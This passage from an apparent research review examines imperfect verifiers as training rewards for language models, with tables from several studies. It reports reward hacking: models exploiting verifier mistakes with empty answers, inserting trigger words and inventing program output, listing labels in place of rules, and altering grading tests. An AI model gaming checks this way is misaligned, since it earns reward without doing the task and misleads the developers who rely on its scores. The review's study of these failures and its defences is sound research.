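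They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different verifiers. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, mostly with numerical answers, while the Principia Collection has 248,748 generated problems with more complex answers. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Right on disputed cases | Score after DeepScaleR | Score after Principia Collection |
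|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference for simple answers but a large one for complex answers. General-verifier, a small model trained to match answers, was far more accurate than Math-Verify on the disputed cases, yet training with it on the Principia Collection made the model worse, lowering its AIME 2024 score from 12.5% to 0.4%. GPT-OSS-120B may have had some advantage, because a majority vote among its own answers produced the collection's answer key.

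Tools can help a matcher with calculations. Feng, An and colleagues (2025) built CoSineVerifier, a model with 4 billion parameters that can call Python and a unit converter to check, for instance, whether a formula with physical constants gives the number in the answer key. They report 91.9% accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of difficult matching decisions, compared with 88.7% for o3. A version without tools scored 85.4%, but it also wrote no reasoning and started from a different model, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

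The matcher needed training as well as access to the tools. After learning from examples, it was right in 76.9% of the cases where it used a tool. Reinforcement learning raised this to 90.0%. The reward added half a point for a right verdict reached with a tool and subtracted half a point for a wrong verdict reached without one.

Feng and colleagues also used the matcher as a reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model on 42,000 competition problems. This reward improved scores by 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and by 1.8 to 6.0 points on AIME 2025, depending on the comparison. Each exam has only 30 problems, though averaging over 32 attempts makes the scores steadier.

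### A better matcher that made a worse reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a matcher's accuracy carries over to training. It measured matchers against GPT-4o's verdicts on 8,000 fixed answers from four mathematics datasets, then used several of the same matchers as rewards. On a sample, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

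When three rule-based matchers checked answers from a strong reasoning model, nearly every answer they accepted was right, with a precision of about 99% or higher. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, ranged from 95% on the easier datasets to 78% for the weakest matcher on the hardest one. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. Recall also fell as the models producing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

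To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a language model checks only the answers that the rule-based matcher rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of it. The second column of the table gives the language model's precision and recall on answers that Math-Verify rejected, averaged over the four datasets. The first two training columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA Diamond after training on general science questions.

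| Source of reward | Precision / recall on rejected answers | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with an untuned 1.5B reasoning model | 0.68 / 0.49 | 57.3 | not given | not given |
| Hybrid with the same model, fine-tuned to match answers | 0.73 / 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
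| Hybrid with general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The untuned hybrid scored 2.3 points higher than rules alone but took 25.7% more training time. Fine-tuning improved the small model on both measures of accuracy but made it a worse reward on DeepScaleR, the only dataset where the researchers trained with both versions. On the other two datasets, the fine-tuned version did worse than rules alone. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned version rose sharply, and the share of answers GPT-4o judged right later fell steeply. The 55.6 is the best score before that decline.

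This is reward hacking. The model in training had learned to earn reward through the verifier's mistakes instead of by solving the problems, and many of its answers had no mathematical content. This can happen without any plan to cheat. The model produces a few such answers by chance, the verifier accepts some of them, and training makes them more common.

xVerify-3B, a different kind of verifier, gives its verdict directly, without writing out reasoning. In this respect it resembles a learned reward model, but it also receives the answer key. When it replaced the language model in the hybrid, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The model trained with this reward scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, at least as high as any other version.

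Huang and colleagues also gave the verifiers answers designed to fool them. xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of any main kind, while the fine-tuned generative verifier accepted up to 35%. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning, and they recommend verifiers that give a verdict directly.

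The recommendation is reasonable but is based on few models. General-verifier also writes out its reasoning and accepted up to 28.5% of the misleading answers, yet the training runs that used it showed no hacking. The run with the untuned model showed none either, although that model was also easy to fool. Perhaps the models being trained were too weak to find the verifiers' mistakes. Hacking might also explain why general-verifier did badly as a reward on the Principia Collection, where no rule-based matcher checked the answers first, but the final scores can't confirm this.

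### How much signal is left

If a verifier's errors are random, a simple factor describes their effect:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-accept rate} - \text{false-reject rate}$$

J is the difference t − f from the discussion of selection. The earlier verifier accepts 20% of wrong candidates and rejects 10% of right ones, so its J is 0.7. If the model is right 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 for a right answer, 0.2 for a wrong one and 0.41 overall. Subtracting the overall average leaves +0.49 for right answers and −0.21 for wrong ones. A perfect verifier would leave +0.7 and −0.3. The verifier's errors shrink both numbers to 70% of their size without changing their signs, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

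Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for GRPO. Let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where τ is training time. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same three patterns when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipped some of the verdicts at random. They conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

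That estimate is too optimistic for late training. According to the paper's equations, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/τ² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/τ if it sometimes does. Eliminating nine-tenths of the remaining errors then requires increasing the training time τ tenfold instead of about threefold.

The equation also implies that false accepts slow learning more than false rejects do when the model is weak. Suppose 90% of the model's answers are wrong and J is 0.3. If all the verifier's errors are false rejects, σ is 0.17. If they are all false accepts, σ is 0.44, and learning is about 2.6 times slower than with false rejects. False accepts also did more harm in the experiments. At a J of 0.3, *Checking the Checkers* reports final scores of 16.0% with mostly false rejects and 14.6% with mostly false accepts, compared with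 20.8% without noise.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards, but others tolerate less. In one study covered by the review, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, despite the higher J of 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final score when training stops after a fixed number of passes or includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

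### Errors that a model can learn

J is misleading when the verifier's errors depend on something the model can control. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also any answer that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 2% of wrong answers, J is 0.98. But training rewards the phrase, so the model uses it more and more. Once every answer contains it, the false-accept rate is 100% and J is zero. A value of J measured before training applies only to the answers the model gave then. The equation above can use changing rates, but it then gives the direction of learning only at a given moment.

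Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can always calculate the right answer. They added errors to the verifier and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B.

| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
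| Accepts answers close to the right one | accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy collapses almost to zero |

The last two rows differ because the two words affected the rest of the response differently. With "Certainly", the model added the word at the start and mostly still did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like a program and then made up the program's output. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% for training without errors.

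Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage GRPO would give answers containing the trigger if the verifier were perfect. A common trigger with a negative average tends to cause collapse, because answers that contain it are usually wrong. One with a positive average tends to make accuracy level off. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears before it does any harm.

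Training can even go worse with a verifier that has a lower error rate. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that passed by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it. Training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

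False rejects did much less damage, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected everything in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. But if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't avoid the false rejects and can't learn from those problems.

Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

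These were artificial errors on one simple task. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, also finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while false accepts that a model can learn to trigger make accuracy level off or collapse. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, most tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. None trained agents on long tasks with an imperfect verifier. Only seven studies tested a defence against learnable false accepts during training.

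The reliance on Qwen matters because some of its results are hard to interpret. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the rest for more than half of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Qwen's improvement on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward works.

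### Can a model game a program?

Models can still hack a program-made reward if the program doesn't check everything that matters, although some researchers have argued that such rewards practically eliminate reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic benchmark where models had to find a general rule that sorts examples into two groups, but the program checked only whether the examples ended up in the right groups. After training, one model listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks, and the program accepted these answers even though it ran exactly as written.

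Software tests have similar gaps. In an audit covered by the review, for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. The risk is greater if the model can change the files that grade it, because it may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. In one set of experiments, two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. Even a faultless proof checker can reward a proof of a badly translated statement.

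Gaps in the tests do not always lead to reward hacking, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three model families with weak tests for short Python programs, and the share of false accepts stayed flat or shrank during training. According to the review, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Still, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that an inspection before training could have identified.

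Other rewards computed by programs have also been reliable. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, using a separate checking program for each theorem, written by a language model. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the trained model's outputs. Two of the 101 counterexamples the programs had accepted were wrong, and two of the 76 they had rejected were right. There was no sign of reward hacking.

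Programs therefore remain the safer choice where they cover the whole task. Rule-based matchers mostly err by rejecting right answers, which lowers accuracy somewhat but gives the model little to exploit. Huang and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained with rules alone. Where rules reject too many right answers, their hybrid is a sensible compromise, although the additional answers it accepts depend on the language model alone. Developers who use it should regularly check a sample of the newest answers from the model being trained with a more reliable verifier, since accuracy on old answers would not have revealed the failure at step 450.

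### Lean in place of an answer key

Training without an answer key is riskier. One simple approach rewards whichever answer most of the model's attempts share, but this reinforces any mistake the model makes consistently. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check in Lean. The model answers each problem eight times, and the system translates only the most common answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

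If Lean finds no proof of the most common answer, the system sets that answer aside and rewards the others according to how common each one is among them. In Mrs. Lim's problem, the most common answer is 504. If Lean finds no proof of it, each 616 gets about +1.2 after GRPO's rescaling, each 329 gets −0.5 and the single 176 gets −2.3. Each 504 gets only −0.05, so training hardly discourages the unproved answer.

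This works well here because 616, the second most common answer, is correct. But if 616 had been the most common answer and the translation into Lean had failed, the same rule would have rewarded the most common wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other subjects.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
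|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Most common answer | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Lean, with no reward if there is no proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, with the most common answer rewarded anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean, with the runner-up rule (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

When trained with JURY-RL, all three models scored within 0.4 points of their results when trained with the answer key. Rewarding answers even when Lean had not proved them worked worse than not using Lean at all, and the two Qwen models' AIME scores fell to zero.

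The averages for Qwen2.5-7B are equal, but the results differ by benchmark. The answer key gave better results on AIME 2024, by 18.3% to 13.8%, while JURY-RL did better on MMLU-Pro. Across the five mathematics benchmarks, these results put the answer key 1.5 points ahead for that model, but a separate comparison in the paper puts JURY-RL ahead by the same amount, so it is unclear which reward is better for mathematics.

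The Lean check also made many mistakes, mainly because of the translation step. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for the language model judge. It accepted 88.0% of right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Training still went almost as well as with the answer key, even though about one in six of the answers the Lean check accepted was wrong. These errors may have been hard for the model to learn to trigger, because it had to make a wrong answer its most common one and also get that answer through the translation and proof. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might learn to do this.
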